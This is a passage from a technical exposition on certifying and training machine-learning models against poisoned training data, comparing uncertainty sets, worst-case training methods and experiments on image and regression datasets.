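If the adversary can only insert points, all the genuine points are still in the data. In the worst case, the 100 inserted points all have loss 0. The model's average loss on the 9,900 genuine points is then $100/9{,}900$, or 1.01 percent, which is only slightly above the training loss of 1 percent.

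If the adversary could replace points, 100 genuine points may be missing. In the worst case, the model has loss 1 on each missing point and loss 0 on each point the adversary put in its place. The average loss on the original sample is then $200/10{,}000$, or 2 percent. If the loss on a single point can be as high as 50, that average could be as high as 0.51. If the loss has no upper limit, the average on the original sample cannot be bounded.

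When corruption only inserts points, the clean sample is a subset of the training data, so the learner can bound the loss on it by reweighting the training points. If corruption replaces clean points instead, the learner must also allow for the points that were removed. The data contain no information about the loss on those points, so the bound depends on the largest loss the model could have anywhere in the data space.

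The same argument works for distributions. With insertion, $P^c=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha N$, where $N$ is the distribution of the poison. Since $N$ is never negative,

$$P(A)\ \le\ \frac{P^c(A)}{1-\alpha}\qquad\text{for every event }A .$$

When an adversary inserts a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the corrupted distribution is $P^c=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha N$, where $P$ is the clean distribution and $N$ is the distribution of the inserted data. Then $P\le P^c/(1-\alpha)$, so $P$ gives no weight to places where $P^c$ has none. Any distribution $Q$ that satisfies the same inequality could be the clean one, because the adversary could have inserted $N=(P^c-(1-\alpha)Q)/\alpha$. With unlimited data, the set of all such $Q$ is therefore the smallest uncertainty set guaranteed to contain the clean distribution. The worst-case loss over this set is the average loss over the $1-\alpha$ share of the data with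 the highest losses, known as conditional value-at-risk.

If the adversary only deletes data, the inequality reverses. Vallinayagam and colleagues describe deletion as selective censoring, where each point survives with a probability that depends on its value. If a share of at least $1-\alpha$ survives, then $P^c(A)\le P(A)/(1-\alpha)$. The clean distribution may now put up to $\alpha$ of its mass where no data remain, so deletion is enough to make the certificate depend on the largest possible loss.

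Replacement is not always so much worse than insertion. When the task is to tell two known distributions apart, Vallinayagam and colleagues show that replacement at rate $\alpha$ requires no more data, up to a constant factor, than insertion at rate $2\alpha$, and that the 2 in that rate cannot be lowered in general. But the learner in that task knows both candidates, and therefore what could be missing. A learner who wants a certificate without assumptions about $P$ does not know what could be missing. In the example with 10,000 points, allowing for insertions adds 0.0001 to the training loss, while allowing for replacements adds 0.01, a hundred times as much.

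### Radii for KL and chi-square

KL from the data to the candidate, which is infinite if any poison lies where clean data never fall, can also be large when clean data fall there only rarely. Suppose a category has probability one in a million under the clean distribution, and the adversary uses it for all of the poison, so that it makes up 1 percent of the observed data. The divergence is then about

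$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\,\ln 0.99\ \approx\ 0.082 .$$

For comparison, the counting argument gave a radius of 0.0095 for ten categories and 10,000 clean points. The divergence grows without limit as the category becomes rarer, so $\alpha$ alone does not determine a sufficient radius.

The other direction, from the candidate to the data, works for insertion. The clean distribution exceeds $P^c$ by a factor of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, so the log ratio is at most $\ln(1/(1-\alpha))$ everywhere, and so is its average:

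$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^c)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln\frac{dP}{dP^c}\right]\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

A similar bound holds for chi-square divergence, a common alternative to KL that averages squared relative differences. For discrete distributions it is

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,Q')=\sum_i\frac{(q_i-q'_i)^2}{q'_i}=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\frac{q}{q'}\right]-1 .$$

Since the ratio is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, the divergence $\chi^2(P\|P^c)$ is at most $1/(1-\alpha)-1=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=1\%$, the required radii are 0.01005 for KL and 0.0101 for chi-square.

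Neither radius can be smaller if the set must cover the clean distribution under every attack. If all the poison lies where clean data never fall, the ratio is exactly $1/(1-\alpha)$ at every clean point, and both bounds hold with equality. The largest radius is therefore necessary for the crudest attack, which a person looking at the data might spot at once. Poison that resembles clean data changes the distribution less, so a smaller radius would be enough to cover the clean distribution.

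These radii assume unlimited data. When the sample is finite and an adversary inserts points, the same calculation shows that a set of radius $\ln(1/(1-\alpha))$ around $\hat P_n$ contains the empirical distribution of the genuine points. The learner can't cover $P$ itself just by adding a sampling term to the radius, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With the divergence taken in this direction, $P$ also lies outside the set whenever some category is missing from the sample. The learner can instead use a set that handles sampling and corruption in separate steps, or restrict the model class and bound the sampling error of the losses directly.

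When an adversary can replace examples, KL and chi-square divergence can be infinite in both directions, because the adversary can add points where clean data never fall and delete every example of some rare category. TV distance remains at most $\alpha$ wherever the adversary moves the mass.

### Wasserstein radii and the distance to the poison

Wasserstein distance depends on the share of points the adversary changes and how far those points move. Let $D$ be the diameter of the data space, the largest distance between any two possible data points. An adaptive adversary changes at most $\alpha n$ points, each with weight $1/n$, and none can move farther than $D$. The Wasserstein distance between the clean and observed empirical distributions is therefore at most $\alpha D$.

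For high-dimensional data in a bounded space, corruption can add little to the radius compared with sampling error. In the 10-dimensional unit cube with $D=1$, 1 percent corruption adds at most 0.01, while sampling error at a million points requires at least 0.059. The lower limit on the sampling term falls to 0.01 only at about 48 trillion points.

If the data space is unbounded, no radius is large enough for every attack. Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, works out the radius for inserted poison. The triangle inequality gives

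$$W(\hat P_n,P)\ \le\ W(\hat P_n,P^c)+W(P^c,P)\ \le\ \zeta+\alpha\,W(N,P),$$

where $\zeta$ is the sampling term for the corrupted distribution. The bound on $W(P^c,P)$ follows from a simple transport plan that leaves the share $1-\alpha$ in place and carries only the poison to where clean data belong.

The learner doesn't know $W(N,P)$, the distance from the poison to the clean distribution. Farokhi assumes that the mixture of clean and poisoned data has thin tails, which ensures that this distance is finite but doesn't give its value. With $\alpha=1\%$ and poison at a distance of a million, the corruption term is 10,000. If the learner fixes the radius in advance and allows, for example, 0.1 for corruption, the guarantee holds only for poison at an average distance of at most 10.

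Wasserstein sets do better than TV sets when the adversary can alter many points but only slightly. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) defines oblivious and adaptive adversaries for any measure of discrepancy between distributions, so the limit on the adversary can be a Wasserstein distance. If the adversary may edit every image in a dataset but the average change is at most 0.001, the corruption term in a Wasserstein radius is 0.001, while a TV set might need radius 1 because every point has changed.

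### The price in loss

The required radii for TV, KL and chi-square are all close to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small, but equal radii have very different effects on the certificate. In a TV set of radius $\alpha$, the worst-case distribution can move $\alpha$ of the mass from the lowest losses to the highest, which adds at most $\alpha$ times the range of the loss.

In the earlier calculation with reweighted points, a small KL radius $r$ added about $\sigma\sqrt{2r}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss. (The order of KL's arguments makes little difference for small shifts.) With $r=\ln(1/(1-\alpha))\approx\alpha$, the addition is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\alpha}$, compared with about $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$ for chi-square. At $\alpha=1\%$, these are $0.14\sigma$ and $0.10\sigma$. Because of the square root, reducing $\alpha$ by a factor of 100 reduces the addition only by a factor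 of 10.

The table shows how much each set adds to the training loss of two models at $\alpha=1\%$, with unlimited data. The loss is 0 or 1, and one model is wrong on half the data and the other on 1 percent of it.

| Uncertainty set | Radius | Added if wrong on 50% | Added if wrong on 1% | Valid for replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighting by a factor of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ | none | 0.005 | 0.0001 | no |
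| TV | 0.0100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | yes |
| Chi-square, candidate to data | 0.0101 | 0.050 | 0.010 | no |
| KL, candidate to data | 0.01005 | 0.071 | 0.017 | no |

For the model that is wrong on half the data, the KL set adds seven times as much to the worst-case error as the TV set, even though the TV set also protects against replacement. This is because the KL set contains distributions that could not be the clean one if the adversary only inserted points. Changing the weight of every point slightly barely increases the KL divergence, so the worst case can shift 7 percent of the mass from right answers to wrong ones. Sampling error resembles many small changes like these, but a poisoner with 1 percent of the data makes a large change to a small share of it. The KL set adds less than the TV set only if the model is wrong on fewer than about one in 400 points.

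When the adversary can only insert points, KL and chi-square sets have one advantage over TV sets. Their certificate is finite even if the loss is unbounded, because the distributions in them put weight only on observed points. However, $\sigma$ is then the standard deviation on the observed data, including the poisoned points, and an attacker can inflate it with a few extreme points. The simple reweighting set also gives a finite certificate, and that certificate is never larger, so the main reason to choose KL or chi-square for insertion would be computational convenience.

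An effect of order $\sqrt\alpha$ standard deviations is possible when the loss is concentrated on rare points. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* uses a pair of distributions in its lower bound that shows this. At $\alpha=1\%$, the first takes the value 0 with probability 99% and the values $10\sigma$ and $-10\sigma$ with probability 0.5% each. The second takes the value 0 with probability 99% and $10\sigma$ with probability 1%. Moving 0.5% of the mass turns one into the other, but their means differ by $0.1\sigma$. A learner that knows only the loss's standard deviation under the clean distribution can never rule out an effect of this size. This is consistent with the TV bound of $\alpha$ times the range, which is $0.2\sigma$ here because the range is $20\sigma$.

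A Wasserstein set gives no smaller a bound than a TV set if the poison can be anywhere in a bounded space. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is poisoned, the space has diameter $D$, and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the standard bound on how much the Wasserstein set adds to the expected loss is $L\alpha D$. The TV bound is $\alpha$ times the range of the loss. That range is at most $LD$, so the Wasserstein bound is at least as large. The Wasserstein set helps when the learner has reason to think that the poison is close to the clean data.

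### A fixed number of poisoned points

So far the corruption rate has stayed fixed as the data grow. This is realistic if an attacker controls a share of the sources, such as 1 percent of the users contributing to a dataset. But another attacker may be able to publish only 250 web pages, no matter how many the learner collects. With a fixed number $m$ of poisoned points, $\alpha=m/n$ falls as $n$ grows, and the floor disappears in the limit.

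The corruption term $m/n$ shrinks faster than the sampling term, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. With enough data, sampling error is therefore the larger part of the radius. The two are equal when

$$\frac mn=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n=\frac{2m^2}{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

For $m=250$, ten categories and 95 percent confidence, this gives $n=125{,}000/9.93$, or about 12,600.

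| Data points | Corruption rate | Sampling term | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.070 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| 12,600 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 100,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 0.0095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 |

With a million training points, the 250 poisoned ones account for only a tenth of the radius. The crossover grows with the square of $m$, so 2,500 poisoned points raise it to about 1.26 million.

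Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, find that the loss of trained models depends on the poisoned share in the same way. They study training spread over several machines, each of which may hold some corruptible points. For smooth losses that rise fast enough away from their minimum, they prove that the unavoidable excess loss is proportional to the corruptible share of the points, and they give a training method that attains this order. They measure the excess on the points the adversary cannot corrupt, so it includes no sampling error. If the number of corruptible points is fixed, the excess falls like $1/n$.

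The sample size at which the sampling term overtakes the corruption term also depends on how the learner handles sampling error. In the 10-dimensional cube, the Wasserstein sampling term shrinks so slowly that it is the larger one from about 2,300 points on. A learner who gives up coverage needs a much smaller allowance for sampling error, so the corruption term from the 250 poisoned points stays larger up to a bigger sample size. For one model chosen in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the allowance is 1.96 standard errors, or $0.98/\sqrt n$. The corruption term $250/n$ exceeds it until there are about 65,000 points.

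## Training on the worst case

The radius determines which distributions belong to the uncertainty set. Training must then find the model with the lowest worst-case loss over that set. Sorting the training losses gives the worst distribution in a TV set, and adding a KL step requires only a search over a single number, so neither requires checking infinitely many distributions one at a time.

### Replacement and insertion

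Take the TV set of radius $\alpha$ around $\hat P_n$, which guards against replacement. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on the $i$-th training point and $\ell_{\max}$ the largest loss it can have on any possible data point. In the worst case, a share $\alpha$ of the observed mass moves from the points with the lowest losses to a point with loss $\ell_{\max}$. The average loss of the rest is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The worst-case loss is therefore

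$$\max_{\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat P_n)\le\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)]=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CVaR}+\alpha\,\ell_{\max}.$$

Bennouna and Van Parys prove a more general version, which also allows for small errors in every data point.

If the adversary can only insert points, the worst case is the CVaR alone. Suppose ten training points have losses $0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1.0$, with $\alpha=20\%$ and $\ell_{\max}=2$.

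| Corruption | Worst case | Calculation | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | the data are as they should be | 5.5 / 10 | 0.55 |
| Insertion | the two lowest losses are poison | 5.2 / 8 | 0.65 |
| Replacement | the two lowest losses took the place of two losses of 2 | (5.2 + 4) / 10 | 0.92 |

If $\ell_{\max}$ were 10, the replacement certificate would rise to 2.52 on the same training data, while the insertion certificate would stay at 0.65. This difference does not affect training if $\ell_{\max}$ is the same for every model, because the term $\alpha\,\ell_{\max}$ is then a constant and the learner picks the model with the lowest CVaR with either certificate.

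When the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, training on the worst case selects the same model as minimizing the training error. A model with training error $e$ has a worst-case error of $e+\alpha$ under replacement and $e/(1-\alpha)$ under insertion, up to a maximum of 1. The formula for replacement assumes that every model is wrong somewhere in the data space. Both formulas increase with $e$, so the model with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error. Training on the worst case can select a different model only if the loss is graded, like squared error or cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label).

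Since the order of the losses changes with the model, it helps to have a formula that doesn't involve sorting. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave one in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_t\ \Big\{t+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\ell_i-t,\,0)\Big\}.$$

This works because a worst-case distribution under insertion gives each training point a weight of at most $1/((1-\alpha)n)$, and each loss $\ell_i$ is at most $t+\max(\ell_i-t,0)$. The expression in braces is therefore an upper bound on the worst case for every $t$. The bound is exact if $t$ lies between the losses that the worst case drops and those it keeps. In the example, $t=0.5$ gives 0.69 and $t=0.2$ gives the exact value, 0.65.

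The learner can now solve an ordinary minimization problem over $\theta$ and $t$ together. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, as in linear and logistic regression, the expression is convex and standard solvers find the global minimum. For replacement, the learner multiplies the expression by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha\,\ell_{\max}$.

### Adding the sampling error

To cover $P$ against an adaptive adversary, Bennouna and Van Parys expand the TV set to include every distribution within KL divergence $r$ of one of its members. If the resulting set is enlarged slightly, the probability that it doesn't contain $P$ falls like $e^{-rn}$.

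They show that the worst case over this larger set takes only one more step. Start from the worst distribution in the TV set, and let it have losses $\ell_j$ with weights $w_j$. The worst-case loss after the KL step is

$$\min_{\eta\,\ge\,\ell_{\max}}\ \Big\{\eta-e^{-r}\prod_j(\eta-\ell_j)^{w_j}\Big\}.$$

The proof that this is an upper bound uses the fact that an arithmetic mean is never below the corresponding geometric mean. Let a candidate distribution have weights $q_j$ on the same points, with $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,q)\le r$. For any $\eta\ge\ell_{\max}$,

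$$\eta-\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\ \ge\ \sum_j w_j\,\frac{q_j}{w_j}(\eta-\ell_j)\ \ge\ \prod_j\Big(\frac{q_j}{w_j}(\eta-\ell_j)\Big)^{w_j}=\ e^{-\mathrm{KL}(w\|q)}\prod_j(\eta-\ell_j)^{w_j}.$$

Mass that the candidate puts on other points only adds non-negative terms to the left side. The same inequality holds for every other starting distribution in the TV set. The product is smallest for the starting distribution with the highest losses, so it is enough to start from it.

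In the ten-loss example, the worst distribution in the TV set has weight 0.1 on each of the losses 0.3 to 1.0 and weight 0.2 on the loss 2. For $r=0.01$, the expression in braces is 1.046 at $\eta=3$, 1.006 at $\eta=5.5$ and 1.029 at $\eta=10$. The minimum is about 1.006, compared with 0.92 before the KL step. The new worst-case distribution puts about 26 percent of its mass on the loss 2 instead of 20 percent. (A radius of 0.01 is far too small for ten data points. It suits roughly ten thousand, so each loss in the example stands for about a thousand points.)

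Bennouna and Van Parys also give an upper limit for the best $\eta$, here about 109. Repeatedly halving the interval from 2 to 109 locates the best value to within 0.01 in 14 steps.

Against an oblivious adversary, the KL step comes before the TV step in the uncertainty set. Finding the worst case is again a finite convex problem, but Bennouna and Van Parys prove the bound only for one model at a time and in the limit of large $n$.

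### Training a neural network

Training a neural network this way requires the gradient of the worst-case loss, which is a maximum over the distributions in the uncertainty set. By Danskin's theorem, the learner can compute this gradient by finding the worst distribution for the current model, holding it fixed, and taking the gradient of the expected loss under it. The worst distribution changes with the model, but a small change in it has no first-order effect on the loss because it already maximizes that loss.

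This is the basis of the training method that Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, apply to image classifiers. They repeat the following steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training points.
2. If the set allows for noise, perturb each input to raise its loss. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it.
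3. Compute the loss at each perturbed input.
4. Find the worst-case weights. With a TV set alone, sort the losses, remove the weight of the lowest share $\alpha$ and give it to a point with the largest possible loss. With a KL step, solve a small convex problem.
5. Change the parameters to lower the weighted sum of the losses.

Nobody can search all possible images for the one with the largest loss, so Bennouna and colleagues use the largest loss in the batch. If the ten losses from the example form a batch, the points with losses 0.1 and 0.2 get no weight, those with losses 0.3 to 0.9 keep a weight of 0.1 each, and the point with loss 1.0 gets 0.3. The network therefore learns most from the points it fits worst, and those points may be poisoned.

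Reweighting adds little training time. Bennouna and colleagues timed one pass over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It took 0.24 minutes with ordinary training, 2.60 minutes with perturbations, and 2.75 minutes with perturbations and reweighting. Most of the added time comes from the perturbations, which a learner can leave out if the only concern is wholly corrupted points.

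### When the solution is only approximate

Training a neural network rarely finds the best model, but this doesn't invalidate the certificate. When the uncertainty set covers the clean distribution, the worst-case loss bounds the clean loss for all models at once, including a badly trained one. Poor training only means that some other model would have had a lower certificate.

Errors in the inner maximum are more serious, because an incomplete search for the worst case underestimates the worst-case loss. In the batch of ten, using the largest observed loss of 1.0 instead of the true maximum of 2 gives a worst-case loss of 0.72 instead of 0.92. Projected gradient descent can also underestimate it, because the harmful perturbation it finds may not be the most harmful one.

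Splitting the data into batches also lowers the result. Suppose the first batch contains the losses 0.1 to 0.5 and the second 0.6 to 1.0. Even with the correct $\ell_{\max}=2$, the worst-case losses are 0.68 and 1.08, which average 0.88. The worst case for the full data removes the two smallest losses, 0.1 and 0.2, while the worst cases for the separate batches remove the smallest loss in each, 0.1 and 0.6.

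By contrast, an error in $t$ or $\eta$ leaves the certificate valid, because every allowed value of these variables gives an upper bound. A poor choice only makes the certificate higher than necessary.

If the set allows only for poisoned points and sampling error, the learner can compute a proper certificate after training. One pass over the data gives all the losses, and an upper limit on the loss can replace $\ell_{\max}$. But cross-entropy has no natural upper limit. If a network gives the correct label a probability of one in a million somewhere in the data space, its loss there is 13.8, which adds 1.38 to the certificate at $\alpha=10\%$. For comparison, guessing at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

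The learner can avoid this by training on cross-entropy and certifying the error rate, which never exceeds 1. A network with a training error of 5 percent would then have a certificate of 15 percent at $\alpha=10\%$, before the allowance for sampling error. If the set also allows perturbations, the learner needs an upper bound on the loss over the allowed perturbations, and projected gradient descent can't provide one.

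### Small changes to every training point

An adversary may prefer to change all the training points slightly, for example by adding faint patterns to photographs while leaving the labels correct. A TV set is useless here, but if no point has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, the learner can replace each loss with an inflated loss, the highest loss at any point within $\varepsilon$ of the observed one:

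$$\ell^{\varepsilon}(\theta,z)=\max_{\|z'-z\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,z').$$

The original clean point is among the $z'$, so the inflated loss at the observed point is at least the true loss at the clean one. The average inflated loss is therefore an upper bound on the average loss over the clean sample. Minimizing this average is called adversarial training, the standard defense against small perturbations at test time. *Provable Defense Against Delusive Poisoning* (Tao et al., 2021) proposed using it against poisoned training data. A learner who expects perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ both in the training data and at test time must inflate the losses over a distance of $2\varepsilon$, since the two can add up.

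Adversarial training can be combined with protection against wholly corrupted points. The closed form for replacement stays the same, except that the CVaR averages inflated losses. Bennouna and Van Parys prove this general version.

For linear models the inflated loss has an exact formula. If the prediction is $\theta^\top x$, the loss is the absolute error $|\theta^\top x-y|$ and only the inputs may move, then the inflated loss is

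$$|\theta^\top x-y|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|.$$

The worst perturbation pushes each input along $\theta$, which changes the prediction by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients, a technique statisticians have long used to reduce overfitting. Bennouna and Van Parys show that a similar calculation for linear classifiers gives almost exactly the support vector machine, a classic method for separating two classes with a wide margin.

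### A penalty on steep losses

Farokhi avoids computing the worst case over a Wasserstein set and minimizes an upper bound instead. The bound is the training loss plus the radius $\rho$ times $L(\theta)$, the most that the model's loss can change per unit of distance, which is known as its Lipschitz constant:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,z_i)+\rho\,L(\theta).$$

This objective contains no maximum over distributions, and it favors models whose loss changes slowly. For a linear model with absolute error, the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{\|\theta\|^2+1}$ if both inputs and labels may move. With $\rho=0.1$, a model with $\|\theta\|=2$ and a training loss of 0.30 has a bound of $0.30+0.224=0.524$. A model with $\|\theta\|=0.5$ and a training loss of 0.36 has a bound of $0.36+0.112=0.472$, so the learner picks the second model even though it fits the data less well.

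The 1 under the square root accounts for the labels. Farokhi's own formulas for linear regression leave it out, so they allow for changes only to the inputs. They give no penalty to a model that ignores its inputs, even though an adversary can change that model's training loss by changing the labels. The general bound is still correct, but without the 1, the certificate for linear regression doesn't cover altered labels.

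Farokhi proves the bound for any model with a Lipschitz loss, but computing the Lipschitz constant for a neural network is difficult. Bounding how much each layer stretches distances and multiplying the results gives an upper bound on the constant, but the true value may be much smaller. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 give an upper bound of 1,024.

### Experiments with poisoned training data

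Farokhi tested the penalty on three datasets: 1,599 red wines with quality scores, 506 Boston neighborhoods with house prices, and 48,842 census records with income levels. He used half of each for training and half for testing. In some tests he replaced the inputs of a share of the training points with random noise. In others he altered labels, giving some wines the top score of 10 or reversing the income level in some census records. The penalized models did better than the unpenalized ones once enough of the data was poisoned, but on the wine data they did worse when none of it was.

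Bennouna and colleagues gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 0, 5, 10 or 25 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a standard image network ten times at each of several values of $\alpha$. When the data were poisoned, setting $\alpha$ above zero lowered the test loss, especially at higher corruption rates, but setting it too high made the network worse. The worst-case training loss exceeded the test loss whenever $\alpha$ was near or above the true corruption rate. This is encouraging because the method only approximates the worst case and so doesn't guarantee this bound.

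They also compared their method with others. The table shows average test errors over ten runs. In the two columns with poison, the networks trained on a random quarter of the data, with 10 percent of the labels wrong. Each method used the settings that did best on a held-out part of the training data.

| Training method | No corruption | Poisoned labels | Poisoned labels and test-time noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
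| KL and TV steps with perturbations | 9.0% | 25.3% | 36.6% |
| TV set alone | 9.8% | 25.3% | 50.6% |
| KL set alone | 9.0% | 28.4% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial training | 10.6% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 9.4% | 28.8% | 52.2% |
| Deep partition aggregation | 15.6% | 35.4% | 49.6% |

When only the labels are poisoned, training with the TV set lowers the error by 3.5 percentage points compared with empirical risk minimization, and the full method does no better than the TV set. The full method has an advantage when the test images are also perturbed, but most of it comes from training on perturbed inputs, since adversarial training alone reduces the error from 52.2 to 40.6 percent. Deep partition aggregation trains many networks on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by voting. It has a higher error on poisoned labels than ordinary training, but it is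 designed to certify individual predictions, which a bound on the average loss doesn't do.

All of these attacks were random, but the theory is about an adversary who chooses the most harmful changes. Bennouna and colleagues cite a 2008 attack on spam filters in which altering 1 percent of the training labels made the filter fail completely. Their experiments show that reweighting helps with careless labeling, but are weaker evidence that it helps against a deliberate attack.

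### Experiments without poison

Other tests of these methods used clean training data and perturbed only the test inputs. These tests mainly concern robust overfitting, in which the error on perturbed test images first falls and then rises during adversarial training, even as the training loss keeps falling. Bennouna and colleagues attribute this to the network adapting to the particular perturbations of its training points, which would have been different for another sample. They prove that the gap between training and test loss is at least as large for adversarial training as it would be for empirical risk minimization on the perturbed data. The proof needs a condition that holds for convex losses but not necessarily for neural networks.

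Adding a KL step reduces the rise in test error late in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, ordinary adversarial training had a test error of 46.8 percent at its best point and 53.9 percent after 200 passes over the data. With the KL step, the error was 47.8 percent at best and 49.6 percent at the end. Stopping ordinary adversarial training early gave a lower error, 46.9 percent, but Bennouna and colleagues note that the error changes steeply around the best point, so it may be hard to stop at the right time.

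In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine KL divergence with Wasserstein distance instead. Their set contains every distribution within KL divergence $\gamma$ of some distribution that is within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the training data. They report that this substantially reduces robust overfitting on benchmark datasets. Their theorems assume clean training data, but by the triangle inequality, the same set would also work for poisoned data if the learner increased $\varepsilon$ by the average distance the adversary moved the points.

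Liu and colleagues prove that their set contains the clean distribution with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\left(\frac4\delta\right)^{m},$$

where $\delta$ shrinks with $\varepsilon$ and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the data space. They acknowledge that $m$ grows exponentially with the dimension, but argue that images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 13 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and 26 for CIFAR-10.

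Even 13 dimensions are too many if the data fill them evenly. In a 13-dimensional unit cube, with distance again measured by the largest coordinate difference, $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives $\delta=0.05$ and $m=10^{13}$. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the bound is vacuous unless $\gamma$ is above 700 million, and a KL set of that radius allows nearly all the mass to move to the worst possible point. The theorem could be useful for such data only if real images occupied a tiny part of the cube. For finite samples, the bound of Bennouna and Van Parys on the probability that their own set misses $P$ contains the same kind of covering number, so for image classifiers both guarantees are in practice informative only in the limit of unlimited data.

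Bennouna and Van Parys tested their combined set on investment decisions, without adding any corruption to the data. They chose portfolios from 100 large American stocks, using 90 trading days of data to pick each portfolio and the following 60 days to test it. They tuned each method on held-out days, choosing from 2,000 parameter settings. Over ten trials between May 2021 and December 2022, the combined set had an average 30-day return of 0.95 percent, compared with −0.08 percent for a Wasserstein set and −1.09 percent for a KL set. A classical method that balances the average return against the worst returns earned 0.15 percent.

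The Wasserstein portfolios were slightly less risky, with a standard deviation of 9.3 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for the combined set. Differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence for any of the methods, because returns varied widely and consecutive test periods overlapped by half. In any case, the study is about markets that change over time, which is distribution shift rather than poisoning.

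## What assumptions about the clean distribution buy

Training on the worst case gives the most weight to the points with the highest losses. Methods from robust statistics, the study of estimation from contaminated data, usually discard such points or limit their influence. The two approaches can produce very different models from the same data, and the choice between them depends on what the learner is willing to assume about the clean distribution.

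Suppose we have ten measurements, nine equal to 0 and one equal to 100, and an adversary inserted at most one of them. The goal is to find the number $\theta$ with the smallest expected squared distance to a clean measurement.

| Method | Calculation | $\theta$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical risk minimization | average of all ten | 10 |
| Training on the worst case | drop a 0, average the other nine | 11.1 |
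| Discarding the highest loss | drop the 100, average the other nine | 0 |

Either of the last two answers can be exactly right. If the adversary inserted one of the zeros, the genuine measurements average 11.1, and if the adversary inserted the 100, they average 0. In either case, picking the wrong answer raises the average squared error by 123. Worst-case training picks 11.1 because it minimizes the largest possible total loss, and if the 100 is genuine, the average loss is at least 988 whatever the learner does. A learner who wanted to minimize the largest possible excess over the loss of the best choice would pick 5.6, halfway between the two.

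### Moving before or after the learner

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the conflict to the order of moves. An adversary who controls a distribution shift moves after the learner and can aim at the chosen model's weaknesses, so the learner should prepare for the worst. A poisoner has already moved when the learner chooses a model, so the learner can try to undo the damage. Blanchet and colleagues therefore associate robust statistics with a best-case problem,

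$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)],$$

where the rectification set $\mathcal R$ contains distributions that the data may have had before the corruption. In the example, if $\mathcal R$ allows the learner to remove one point, the solution is 0.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, turn this into a working method. Their set contains every distribution that the learner can reach by moving data points within a fixed budget, but the cost of a move grows more slowly than its length, for example as the square root. Moving one point by 100 then costs 10, while moving a hundred points by 1 each costs 100, so moving a few outliers a long way uses less of the budget than moving many points a little. If the cost grew as the square of the length, the first option would cost 10,000 and the second still 100. In a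 simulated regression with squared costs, the method pulled all the points toward each other and fitted the wrong line. With the slower-growing cost, it moved only the outliers. On stock option prices, where outliers make the fitted surfaces jagged, the method produced surfaces 30.4 percent smoother than the baseline methods and lowered the average percentage error by 6.3 percent.

The minimized loss in such a problem isn't a certificate, because with a large enough budget the learner can move every point to $\theta$ and report a loss of zero. Moving after the adversary also helps the learner only if it can tell from the data what the adversary did, and it can't tell from the ten measurements whether the 100 is genuine. Chan and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier best-case methods by Jiang and Xie. These methods reproduce several classical robust estimators, but they are justified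 by that resemblance rather than by a guarantee derived from a model of the adversary.

### Outliers and rare genuine points

Chan and colleagues attribute the conflict to the two fields' different assumptions. Distributionally robust learning usually allows the clean distribution to be anything. A distribution that produces 100 once in nine draws is then as acceptable as one that always produces 0, so the learner has no grounds for discarding the 100. Robust statistics usually assumes a family of distributions that rarely produce extreme values. If clean measurements are normal with standard deviation 1, a sample with nine values near 0 and one at 100 must contain poison, since a normal variable lands more than 10 standard deviations from its mean less than once in $10^{22}$ draws.

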